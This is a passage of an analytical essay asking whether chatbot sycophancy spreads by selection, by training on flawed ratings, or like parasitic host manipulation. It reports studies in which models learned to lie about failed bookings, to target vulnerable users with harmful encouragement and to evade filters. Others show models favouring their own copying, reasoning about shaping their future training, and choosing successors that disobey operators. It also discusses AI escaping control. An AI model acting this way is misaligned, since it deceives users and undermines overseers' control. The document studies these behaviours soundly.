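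If the firm retrains the descendants and lowers each one's score by 0.15, the transmission term is −0.15 and the average falls to 0.45. Flattery has become less common even though the more flattering variants still left more descendants. The average would also be 0.45 if the firm retrained only the three descendants of the most flattering variant, which make up half of the new generation, and lowered each of their scores by 0.3.

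*Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025) treats selection as overwhelmed when the transmission term is far larger than the selection term. In the example, the transmission term is only 1.5 times as large, so flattery would have risen if retraining had been slightly weaker.

Flattery can also increase without selection. If the three variants left two descendants each, the selection term would be zero. Training on user ratings could still add 0.1 to every descendant's score, which would raise the average from 0.5 to 0.6, the same increase that selection alone produced.

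Even a large selection term doesn't show that flattery caused a variant to leave more descendants. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) describes the equation as a form of accounting, not a law about how a population must change. The covariance would be the same if the firm had chosen its variants for their coding skill and the best coders happened to flatter most. OpenAI made a similar choice when it kept an earlier flattering version of GPT-4o for its other abilities. The fourth condition requires that flattery itself led to the extra descendants.

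How long a choice's effect lasts also matters. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behavior developers aim for in today's models will strongly influence later and more powerful ones. Developers don't necessarily plan for this, since OpenAI writes its published rules for models to apply no more than three months ahead. If behavior carries over by default, a single release decision could affect several later generations, but the effect would soon disappear if firms largely redesign each model's behavior.

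### Selection among answers inside one model

Some researchers apply evolutionary equations to training itself, which makes the line between training and selection look less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers are flattering and the rest are blunt, and one round of training multiplies the weight of flattering answers by 1.2 and the weight of blunt ones by 0.9. Flattering answers will then make up 0.36/(0.36 + 0.63), or about 36 percent. A biologist would do the same calculation for two strains of bacteria that grow at different rates.

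*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation of this kind for language models in reinforcement learning. Each sequence of steps toward an answer becomes more or less common according to its advantage over the others, with some random variation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the Price equation on a very simple model with a finite set of possible actions, where every term can be calculated exactly. Reward depends on an action's quality, and a separate trait correlates with quality by design. The equation tracked the trait's spread very well, whether the trait started out common or rare.

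This suggests another way flattery could arise as a by-product. If a model's better answers also tend to be its friendlier ones, training on quality can make it friendlier even if nobody rewards friendliness. Users might later enjoy the friendliness, but their enjoyment would not have caused it.

Still, these equations rescale the probabilities of a model's answers. Flattering answers become more likely and blunt ones less likely, but nobody makes an extra copy of the model's weights. The mathematics doesn't by itself show that something is reproducing, because Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising the probabilities of hypotheses in light of evidence, rescales probabilities in the same way even though hypotheses don't reproduce.

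The strong reading, that a trait exists because it increases copying, could hold on a small scale if the thing that spreads is the habit of flattering and the model is its environment. The habit would then be common inside a model because of the ratings it earned. But this would hardly differ from saying that training rewarded flattery, and it would leave out the firms and datacenters that the comparison with parasites is supposed to be about.

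### Training on a flawed measure

Sycophancy may not need an evolutionary explanation. Developers want helpful and honest answers, but training works by increasing a number, which often comes from people's ratings. People sometimes give high ratings to answers that aren't good for them, so a training method that raises ratings effectively will also reinforce those answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

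Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how far this can go within a single model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. The simulated users talked about personal problems as they might to a therapist, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to try something risky, or asked political questions. They gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, training moved the model toward the answers they liked, and the process repeated with the updated model.

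Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage people who wanted to steal or take drugs. When its booking tool failed, it learned to say the booking had gone through, because users couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs down if the model mentioned it. In the political conversations, it came to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

In those experiments, every user rewarded the bad answers. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for the therapy conversations, so they ran them again with a mix of users. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users and give them that encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. The background information about these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also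 targeted them without such hints.

The researchers had trouble preventing this. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but made the model score better on public safety tests. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. The first model then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

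A biologist who found a parasite that affected only susceptible hosts, and had a second tactic for when the first failed, would suspect a long history of selection. Complexity and apparent purpose are evidence of adaptation by Poulin's criteria, but they are much weaker evidence in a trained model, because training can produce elaborate behavior that raises users' ratings without any competition among copies. The experiment did include one small element of selection. The researchers measured the saved version with the highest reward, because a developer would probably choose that one. But the harmful behavior had already grown more extreme during training, so this choice can't have created it.

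Simulated users are a poor guide to how often real people would reward such answers, and Williams and colleagues say theirs resembled only some minorities of real users. They got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also tried rewarding the model for success over longer conversations of up to ten steps, but that training was too unstable to make the behavior clearly worse.

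OpenAI trained its April 2025 update partly on real users' ratings. The resulting model flattered nearly everybody, so people noticed at once. Harmful behavior toward only 2 percent of users would have been much harder to spot, and a variant that behaved this way might do well in a company's user tests.

Selection on a flawed measure can also do harm without any learning. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of very simple models, each consisting of a set of beliefs. Each belief affected the model's test score and had a separate value to the world. Models with higher scores left more descendants, and in the basic version these were exact copies, so no model learned. When scores were unrelated to value, about 35 percent of beliefs in the final populations were harmful but high-scoring, compared with an expected 25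 percent at the start. When scores matched value perfectly, the final populations contained no such beliefs.

In another version, Eicher drew a tenth of the beliefs from a cluster of harmful, high-scoring ones, and beliefs of this type made up about 32 percent by the end. The increase was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the final count also includes harmful, high-scoring beliefs that came from other clusters. The simulation still shows that a flawed measure and natural selection are compatible explanations. Ratings could produce flattery by changing each model's weights, or spread it by determining which models people copy. The explanation that competes with the strong reading is that changes to the weights produce nearly all the flattery.

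### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

These explanations all predict that models will flatter and that users will like it, so further surveys of released models won't decide between them. An experiment could, if researchers trained two lineages of small models with the same recipe for several generations. In one lineage, users would choose which of ten candidates became the parent of the next generation, and in the other, researchers would pick one at random. If flattery rose faster in the first lineage, selection among variants would be contributing to the rise, but if it rose equally in both, training would be enough to explain it.

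The researchers could also take user ratings out of training but still let users choose the parents. If flattery kept rising, selection could increase it without training on ratings. To make sure that users were choosing candidates for their flattery, and not for some ability that came with it, the researchers would need pairs of candidates that differed only in how much they flattered.

Selection would probably be weak in such an experiment, because candidates trained in the same way may differ very little. If the three variants in the earlier example had scores of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 but still left one, two and three descendants, the selection term would be less than 0.007 instead of 0.1. A firm also makes only a few release decisions a year, while a single training run adjusts the weights many thousands of times. For both reasons, training seems much more likely than selection to be the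 main source of flattery in current models. Selection at release more plausibly explains why some of the flattery persists.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo, an AI safety organization, developed it with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Applied to flattery, the method might show how much of an increase came from user ratings and how much from other parts of the reward. It wouldn't measure what happens after training, when a firm decides which variant to release. To measure that, the firm would have to publish flattery scores for the candidates it rejected, the one it chose and the next models it built.

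### Models that reason about their own future

A parasite such as *Ophiocordyceps* can't plan. It makes an ant bite a leaf because earlier fungi that did so left more offspring. A language model, however, has learned from text that describes how developers train, copy and retire models, so it could in principle act on a prediction about what people will do with it next.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether a model's understanding of the word "I" affects its willingness to be copied. They trained five versions of each of five open models, each with a different meaning for "I": the model's weights, the process currently running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 short questions and answers about its identity, and another AI system checked that none of these expressed a wish, a plan or a value judgment.

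The researchers then described a proposal to copy the model, in a situation where the copy would bring no practical benefit. They also asked about copying an unrelated model. These are the average rates of approval across the five models:

| What the model learned that "I" refers to | Approved copying itself | Approved copying an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | 15% | 0% |
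| Its weights | 53% | 29% |
| Its model family | 42% | 19% |
| Its goal | 43% | 16% |
| Its preferences | 45% | 25% |
| The running process | 24% | 13% |

A model that thinks of itself as its weights, family, goals or preferences can exist in several places at once, but one that thinks of itself as a particular running process can't. Hao and Ho conclude that a self-concept that allows for several selves makes a model prefer to replicate itself. Across the four self-concepts that do, approval rose by about 31 percentage points for copying the model itself and by about 22 for copying an unrelated model. Most of the increase therefore looks like a greater tolerance of copying in general, with only eight or nine points specific to the model itself.

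Other answers fit Hao and Ho's interpretation better. The versions with these four self-concepts approved of being shut down and replaced by an identical model in 74 to 95 percent of their answers, compared with 47 percent for the original models. They approved of being replaced by an unrelated model much less often than the original models did. Their answers favored preserving whatever they had learned to call "I", even if the copy that was answering would be shut down.

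Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure a more capable successor. The original models chose a successor that would follow its human operator 96 percent of the time. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made that choice only 41 to 46 percent of the time, and usually chose to train the successor as their own continuation.

All of these were choices among written options in imaginary situations. No model tried to copy itself or had the means to do so, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The study did not involve flattery. It shows that a preference for being copied can arise from a description of what a model is, even if models with that preference have never left more descendants.

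Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned without any such preparation about how its actions might influence later models through training. They noticed this while reading records of tests at Apollo Research, in which the tasks hadn't mentioned training or future models. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but they warn that the same reasoning could preserve goals that developers don't want. Their best guess is that it grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, where a model tries to work out what will earn a high score. If so, training a model to score well on a measure would explain the foresight as well.

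OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. In some cases the model asked the company to exclude its output from training or give it a negative reward. Either would tend to make the behavior rarer in later models, whereas a parasite's traits help the parasite make more copies of itself. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* adds that models sometimes describe later checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

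In terms of the Price equation, this kind of reasoning would mainly affect transmission. A model that behaves well during training so that training won't change its goals will have descendants that resemble it more closely. Some of Hintze's self-copying models did something similar without reasoning, by skipping the instruction that altered their weights. Such reasoning could also affect selection, if a model behaved in a certain way so that people would choose it over its rivals. Neither Højmark and Newman nor Hao and Ho report a model that flattered people for this purpose.

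If a model did flatter users to influence its own future, the flattery still wouldn't meet the fourth condition at first, because it would come from the model's reasoning and not from the success of earlier flatterers. It could meet the condition later if models that reasoned this way left more descendants, and those descendants inherited the tendency. Removing user ratings from training might not stop this kind of flattery if the model still expected users' approval to affect its future.

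### Whether a deployed model has a stake in being copied

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that a deployed model has anything to gain from how people respond to it. He defines deception in biology as sending false information in a way that benefits the sender's survival or reproduction, whether or not the sender is conscious of it. A moth doesn't know that its wings mimic something else, but the future numbers of its genes depend on whether the mimicry works. For a deployed language model, he writes, "nothing about its future propagation depends on how successfully it 'deceives' anyone." He regards apparent deception by a model as an imitation of human behavior, like a chatbot's declaration of undying love.

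Boudry is right about most single conversations, because the running copy that praises a user leaves no descendants and the firm may never look at the exchange. But his claim about what firms do with users' reactions isn't true of every model. GPT-4o stayed in service six more months because some users were attached to it. Their attachment had many causes besides flattery, and flattery isn't always deceptive, but the model's survival depended on its effect on people.

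Boudry cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on "whole systems facing survival pressures." This supports Boudry's argument less than he seems to think, because a model's weights are parameters, and a firm that keeps one variant and shelves another is choosing between sets of parameters. Boudry also places the moth's interests in its genes rather than in the whole moth, so his own account does not require selection to act on whole systems.

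Boudry's requirement that the feedback continue across generations is harder to meet. A moth's wing pattern reflects the survival and death of a vast number of moths. OpenAI restored GPT-4o once, after training had already shaped the model's manner. A few such decisions can keep a flattering model in use or remove it, but they can't gradually make models better at flattery. Selection could do that only if firms repeatedly based new models on earlier ones chosen partly for their flattery. A firm would come much closer to meeting the requirement if it let software test new variants every day and build the next ones from those that users rated highest.

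## Manipulated hosts or breeders who get what they select

Sycophancy is an example on both sides of a published dispute over whether evolution will turn AI systems against people. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) says training may reward it even when it isn't best for the user in the long run. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry mentions it as a sign of how thoroughly people have tamed AI. He writes that companies, regulators and customers press for obedient and helpful systems, "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic."

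A cuckoo chick's call and a spaniel's floppy ears both lead another species to raise the animal that has them. This harms the warbler that raises the cuckoo, but it usually doesn't harm the spaniel's owner. The fifth condition for host manipulation separates the two cases by requiring that a trait work against the interests of those whose behavior it changes.

### The argument for selfish machines

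Hendrycks argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, including heredity, since even a firm that trains a model from scratch usually reuses designs, data and training environments that worked before. Competition between companies and between countries then weakens safety measures, so the systems that spread best become common. Because natural selection often favors selfish behavior, he expects the most influential AI systems to be selfish.

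He calls behavior selfish if it increases a thing's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not it is intentional. His examples from nature include the cuckoo and the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to swallow it. He also imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and one so deeply built into daily operations that switching it off would cause trouble. People are more likely to keep the second.

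*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines "selfish" very broadly, applying it to any trait that expands the influence of AI at people's expense. Its examples include AI that helps people build more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to understand. Hendrycks also counts many cases in which an AI automates a task and leaves someone unemployed, a standard that tractors met when they replaced farm workers.

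The fifth condition is narrower because it requires the person harmed to be the one whose behavior the trait changes. When an employer buys an AI and a worker loses a job, the AI has changed the employer's behavior but harmed the worker, so it hasn't manipulated either of them in the biological sense.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfish AI likely. They accuse Hendrycks of moving between two meanings of natural selection. The broad meaning covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including dog breeding, while the narrow one covers only blind selection, where nobody plans which individuals reproduce. Blind selection is what tends to produce selfish animals, so showing that AI evolves in the broad sense doesn't show that it will become selfish.

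Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between artificial and natural selection because it makes little difference to evolutionary theory. The philosopher Robert Brandon, quoted in *The causes of COVID-19*, likewise calls artificial selection "just one type of natural selection." Boudry and Friederich reply that the choice of words is unimportant, but that predicting which traits will spread requires knowing who or what is doing the selecting.

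The usual test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction. House cats barely qualify, since most choose their own mates. Present AI models qualify easily, because people decide which ones to build, release and discard, and GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. The traits of a domesticated species depend on what its breeders want. Owners often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, and most breeds became meek, but owners who wanted fighting dogs bred them to fight. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe", since an army could breed AI for killing.

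They also doubt that competition between firms makes products more dangerous. Aircraft became safer in a competitive industry, partly because passengers care about safety and an accident can ruin an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. The comparison is weaker for flattery. Everyone hears about a crash, but a user who gets praise for a bad decision may enjoy the praise, never learn that the decision was bad, and rate the answer highly.

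Boudry and Friederich argue that calling a domesticated species "selfish" explains nothing. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people like floppy ears and breed dogs that have them. Saying that the spaniels' genes manipulate breeders by producing irresistibly cute dogs adds nothing to that explanation. Boudry and Friederich say that talk of selfish genes is useful mainly where no agent with intentions does the selecting.

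They make an exception for habits, superstitions and catchy tunes that people copy from one another without much thought. In these cases it can help to ask what benefits the copied thing itself, because it may spread against people's interests. Whether this exception applies to chatbots depends on how much thought goes into choosing one. A firm may discuss a release for weeks, but if it relies on the total of users' thumbs-up clicks, each of which can take only a second, much of the choosing has already happened without reflection.

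### Many breeders and hidden faults

In an April 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller and colleagues objected that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model with open weights, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry quotes them as saying that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology."

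Boudry answers that domestication has usually had many breeders. Thousands of farmers created medieval crop varieties, often without meaning to. He adds that people with different tastes should pull AI in different directions, as they did with dogs. His argument holds for traits on which tastes differ, such as a dog's size. But nearly all dog owners wanted a dog that wouldn't bite them, and almost every breed tolerates people. A liking for praise may be just as widely shared. Conlon and Schwardmann found some sycophancy in every model they surveyed, although similar training methods could also explain that.

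Müller and colleagues also point out that selection continues after a firm has finished its work on a model. Even if the firm selects for docility, the platforms that use the model may select for engagement, content that spreads quickly, or the ability to get past filters. Boudry agrees that this could cause harm, but he calls it breeding by people with bad aims rather than blind selection. He compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive.

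Their main objection is about control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from one author's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains it with a figure from the paper. Breeders have selected animals and plants for traits that don't affect people's ability to control their reproduction, so a cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could erode the advantage that keeps people in charge. Boudry replies that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

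However, a trait can weaken control without making a model more intelligent. The institute cites the rabies virus, which is extremely simple but still manipulates mammals. Flattery may weaken control by affecting the judgment of the people who choose the model. Cheng and colleagues' participants, for example, often took a flattering chatbot to be objective. A farmer who breeds cows for their milk can weigh it on a scale that the cows can't affect, but a chatbot chosen by its ratings can affect those ratings by flattering the people who give them.

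Boudry published a shorter version of his case as a commentary in PNAS. In *Reply to Boudry*, which the journal printed in July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong. They say that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to evaluate them "phenotypically", meaning by how they behave, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing the genetics.

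AI firms differ from dog breeders in how far their mistakes spread. A breeder who misses a rare fault passes it on to a few litters. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous encouragement in one of every 10,000 conversations, and a firm examines 5,000 conversations before release. The chance that the firm sees no example is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61 percent. If people then have 500 million conversations with the chatbot in a week, about 50,000 will include dangerous encouragement.

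Much of the remaining dispute is about how close AI is to escaping human control and how cautious regulators should be. Müller and colleagues note that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have broken into other computers to do so. They say this isn't yet a result of evolution but could let uncontrolled evolution begin. Boudry thinks the danger is further off, though he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI into the wild.

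That question matters less for flattery than it might seem. Pleasing people helps a model spread mainly while people control its copying, and a model that could copy itself would depend less on their approval. So if flattery is manipulation, it manipulates people in their role as breeders.

Both sides also treat control as if it were easy to recognize. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues see such systems as moving closer to an open ecosystem. Boudry still calls this breeding because people chose the tests. But people who choose a test don't necessarily want every trait that scores well on it. If a similar system used customers' ratings as its test, flattery could spread even if nobody wanted it. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable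 AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators will find the distinction between breeding and open ecosystems hard to use until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

### Poodles, sugar beet and cannabis

Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sucrose, or cannabis for more THC, the compound mainly responsible for the high. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they also say that current language models can exploit people's desire for affection and attention. Boudry thinks this is like saying that a poodle's genes manipulate our liking for cuteness, when people selected poodles for fluffiness.

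They disagree partly because "manipulation" can be defined very broadly. In 1978 Dawkins and the zoologist John Krebs proposed that an animal uses signals to exploit another animal's muscles. A male cricket sings and the female walks to his burrow, so he doesn't have to drag her there. She may benefit too, since she needs a mate, but Krebs and Dawkins still called this manipulation because the song serves the singer. By that definition a poodle could manipulate a delighted owner, a case the fifth condition excludes.

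In 1984 Krebs and Dawkins paid more attention to the animal that receives the signal. A dog has to draw back its lips before it bites, so a rival that notices the bared teeth and retreats avoids a wound. Once rivals respond this way, a dog can drive them off by baring its teeth even when it would not bite, and rivals then gain by seeing through the bluff. Krebs and Dawkins expected such conflicts to produce loud, repetitive signals, as senders try to overcome the receivers' resistance. When both animals benefit from the signal, they expected it to be quiet, because neither gains from wasted effort.

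Users who complained about HH, the flattering variant of GPT-4o, were showing this kind of resistance. But how blatantly a chatbot flatters is poor evidence of whether its interests conflict with its users'. Extra praise takes almost no effort to produce, and a firm that wants to avoid complaints has a reason to make the praise more subtle. What happens to the people who respond to the praise is better evidence.

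Most people who buy a poodle for its coat go on liking the coat, and they would probably make the same choice if they knew everything about how breeders had produced it. But someone who buys a puppy on impulse because of its coat, then gives it up a month later, regrets the choice. Even a poodle can therefore fail to serve some of the people it attracts, although nobody would call the breed a parasite for that reason.

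Sugar beet is a poor example of manipulation. Growers and refiners value a beet with more sucrose because they get more sugar from each ton. Someone eating a cake can't taste whether its sugar came from a rich beet or a poor one. The extra sucrose therefore changes what growers plant, and they profit from it. If sugar becomes cheaper and people eat too much, they are harmed, but the trait affects them only through the price.

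THC acts directly on the user. Suppose users buy a stronger plant more often, so growers take more cuttings from it, and some of these users want to cut down but can't. In their case, the plant's strength changes the user's behavior, leads to more copies of the plant, persists for that reason, and works against what the user wants. It meets all five conditions even though a human grower controlled every step of the plant's reproduction. For someone who uses the same plant occasionally and is content with it, the plant is more like a poodle, bred to give people what they want.

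So human control of reproduction doesn't rule out manipulation. Boudry could answer that growers' desire for money explains the plant's strength. That desire does explain why they plant strong cannabis, but the crop makes money only because of what THC does to users. A spaniel breeder's own taste can fully explain floppy ears, whereas an explanation of strong cannabis has to include an effect on someone other than the breeder. It therefore isn't redundant to ask how the plant produces that effect.

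These examples differ in who does the selecting, who responds to the trait and who may lose by it:

| Trait | Who decides what to reproduce | Whose behavior the trait changes | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poodle's fluffy coat | Breeders | Buyers | Buyers who regret getting the dog |
| A sugar beet's sucrose | Plant breeders and growers | Growers and refiners | People who eat more because sugar is cheap |
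| A cannabis plant's THC | Growers | Users | Users who want to cut down |
| A cigarette's addictiveness | Tobacco companies | Smokers | Smokers |
| A cuckoo chick's call | Nobody | Foster parents | Foster parents |
| A chatbot's flattery | Firms, guided partly by ratings | Raters and users | Users who act on bad advice |

Breeders also don't always know what they are selecting. Boudry and Friederich recall that Darwin described a stage between deliberate breeding and natural selection, which he called unconscious selection. People can change a breed without meaning to, just by keeping the animals they like best.

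OpenAI's release of HH fits this description well. The company released it because it wanted a model that people liked, but its own rules discouraged sycophancy, and nobody seems to have wanted a flattering model. In such a case, the breeder's intentions don't explain the trait, so Boudry and Friederich's reason for avoiding talk of selfish replicators is much weaker.

Harm alone doesn't show manipulation either. *AI and the coming mental health zombie apocalypse* compares people who believe AI is conscious to sea turtles that eat plastic bags. The turtles evolved to eat things that look like jellyfish, which worked until there was plastic in the sea. The bags kill turtles, but turtles eating them doesn't cause factories to make more. A chatbot's warmth could mislead people in the same way, but it would be manipulation only if people's response to the warmth helped to spread models that produce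 it.

### What people choose, endorse and benefit from

To apply the fifth condition to a chatbot, one has to decide what a user's interests are. For a biologist, something harms a warbler if it leaves the warbler with fewer descendants, but that standard doesn't suit chatbot users. At least three other standards are possible, and they can conflict: what people choose at the moment, what they endorse on reflection, and what is good for them.

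Judging manipulation by a host's momentary choices would make it almost impossible to find. A user who picks the flattering answer has chosen it, just as a warbler that feeds a cuckoo does what it is inclined to do. Some chatbot behavior is manipulative even by this standard. Many of the people who kept writing to a companion chatbot after it answered their goodbye manipulatively were repeating that they wanted to leave.

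A better standard is whether people still prefer their choice after learning more about it and reflecting. Suppose that 70 of 100 people choose a flattering chatbot over a blunt one. A month later, researchers show those 70 which of the flattering answers were wrong, and 40 still prefer the flattering chatbot. By this standard, those 40 resemble contented poodle owners. The case for manipulation is strongest for the other 30, who rejected their choice after seeing the errors.

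But months of flattery could also affect how people reflect on what they want. Someone told every day that they are right may well endorse the chatbot that says so. The people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o had clearly thought about what they wanted, and many said it had really helped them. Their support could reflect good judgment about the model or be one of its effects. Asking people again after some weeks without the chatbot would help, though anyone who was attached to it might still miss it.

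Judging by what is good for people avoids this problem, but someone else then has to decide what is good. An outsider might disapprove of a lonely person's attachment to a chatbot, even if talking to it is the best part of their day. Experiments can measure some of the harm, such as a lower willingness to apologize after a quarrel with a friend, but people who don't apologize may not always be worse off for it. Part of the loss falls on the friend, who never used the chatbot.

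Smoking is a clearer case, because it makes smokers ill and many of them want to quit, even though they choose each cigarette. No comparable evidence exists for flattery yet, because nobody has measured how many users would reject it after learning how it had affected them.

It also matters who gives the ratings. A paid rater who prefers a flattering answer about a stranger's business plan loses nothing if the plan fails. The trait has changed the rater's behavior but harmed the stranger, so it fails the fifth condition in the same way as the AI that cost a worker a job. OpenAI's April 2025 update used thumbs-up ratings from users, so the people who responded to flattery and the people who received bad advice belonged to the same group, and some were probably the same individuals.

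Buyers and users can have different interests. An employer who pays for a chatbot may want it to catch mistakes, while employees give better ratings to one that praises their drafts. If the employer renews the contract because the employees seem satisfied, the flattery has worked against the employer by pleasing the employees.

### The model as the firm's instrument

In *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks describes Boudry and Friederich's domesticated AI as serving humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine." This qualification matters because a breeder can get exactly the trait they select and use it against someone else.

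In Boudry's example of cigarettes, a tobacco company that makes its product more addictive is exploiting smokers, and the cigarette is its instrument. Similarly, if a firm learns that a chatbot's pleading farewell keeps customers talking, and retains it because long conversations bring in money, the firm is manipulating its customers in the everyday sense. Calling the chatbot a parasite would then draw attention away from the people who could change it. Of the six companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested, the only one that never used manipulative farewells belonged to a public benefit corporation. One app is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that such behavior depends on what the owner wants.

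Something used as a tool can also benefit, because being useful can get it copied. Some parasitic wasps inject caterpillars with virus particles that disable the caterpillars' defenses, which protects the wasps' young inside. The particles don't reproduce in the caterpillars, but the wasps' own chromosomes carry the genes for making them, so those genes spread when the young survive. Likewise, a firm could use a flattering model to keep its customers, and flattering models could become more common as a result.

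The two descriptions differ when a trait also hurts the firm, as HH's flattery hurt OpenAI. In that episode, OpenAI was more like the farmer with the misread scale than like a tobacco company. Its users' reactions had misled it about what it was copying, and it suffered part of the harm.

A firm's response once it understands a trait therefore helps show whether the firm is a manipulated host or a breeder. OpenAI withdrew HH but restored GG, although it knew that GG also flattered users. From then on, the flattery was a known drawback that OpenAI accepted, partly on its users' behalf. A firm can go from being misled by a trait to tolerating it, and perhaps to profiting from it, while the model's weights stay the same. The firm's responsibility grows with its knowledge, whether or not the trait first spread by accident.

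### Smartphones as parasites

In a 2025 article in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, Brooks and the philosopher Rachael Brown applied the idea of parasitism to smartphones. Their article for ScienceAlert defines a parasite as a species that benefits from a close relationship with another species while its host bears a cost. A head louse, for example, feeds on its host's blood and causes itching. Brooks and Brown argue that smartphones take people's time, attention and personal information for the benefit of technology companies and advertisers.

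This definition is broader than that of host manipulation. It requires a benefit to the parasite and harm to the host, but the trait need not have spread because of its effect on the host, and the host's behavior need not change. A louse, for example, can feed on someone who never notices it. A chatbot could therefore be parasitic in Brown and Brooks's sense even if its flattery came entirely from training and had never affected which model a firm released.

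Brown and Brooks's argument also allows that companies may be the real beneficiaries. Downes (2025) quotes a passage from their paper saying that a phone's activity partly reflects the goals of the companies behind it and its apps. If the companies collect the benefit, the phone is more like the louse's mouthparts than the louse itself. Brown and Brooks also don't claim that the relationship is always one-sided. In ANU's *Smartphones*, Brown compares users and phones to hosts and parasites "at least some of the time", and asks whether people can restore a relationship that benefits both.

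Brown says a host must be able to detect exploitation and respond to it. Phone users often can't detect it, because much of it is hidden, and they find it difficult to respond because they have handed over tasks such as memory and navigation to their phones. She suggests that collective action, including legal limits on what the "parasites" may do, might work better than leaving each person to put down the phone. Chatbot users noticed HH's flattery and got it withdrawn, but subtler flattery would be harder to detect.

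## Whether dependence on humans favors harm or help

A parasite that kills its host too quickly may die before it can spread, so its dependence on the host can limit the harm it does. Biologists use this idea to predict how harmful different parasites will become. If some traits of AI models are like host manipulation, similar predictions should work for them, and most rival explanations don't imply such predictions. Goodhart's law, for example, explains why training on ratings produces flattery, but it doesn't imply that chatbots people use for a week will be more harmful than chatbots they keep for years. The commercial explanation comes closest to implying this, because a firm that earns its money from subscriptions has a reason not to drive its customers away.

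### The trade-off between harm and spread

*Death is overrated* recounts Anderson and May's argument that selection favors whichever parasite variant spreads most, which may be a moderately harmful one. A parasite that multiplies faster inside its host has more offspring to pass on, but it also does more damage. Their argument changed biologists' earlier view that parasites would become harmless over time because a parasite that kills its host cuts short its own chance to spread.

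The number of new hosts that a parasite reaches from each infected one depends on how fast it spreads and how long the infection lasts. In a simple version, this number is proportional to

β(α)/(m + α)

Here α is virulence, measured as the rate at which the infection removes hosts, and m is the rate at which hosts disappear for other reasons. β(α) is the transmission rate at virulence α. The average infection lasts 1/(m + α).

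Suppose that transmission rises with the square root of the harm α, so that each extra unit of harm adds less transmission. A small increase in α then raises transmission by a fraction proportional to 1/(2α) and shortens the infection by a fraction proportional to 1/(m + α), where m is the rate at which hosts disappear anyway. These effects balance when α equals m. If m is 0.1 a week, the parasite does best with an α of 0.1, and the average infection lasts five weeks. With an α of 0.4, it would spread twice as fast but for only two weeks, so it would reach 20 percent fewer hosts. If m is 0.5 a week, the best α rises to 0.5.

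For a chatbot, m would be the rate at which people stop using it for reasons other than harm, such as finishing a project, and α the rate at which they leave because it harmed them. Harmful traits should then persist more easily in short relationships, because most users would soon have left anyway. We would expect an app that people try for a week to harm them more than a companion app they keep for years.

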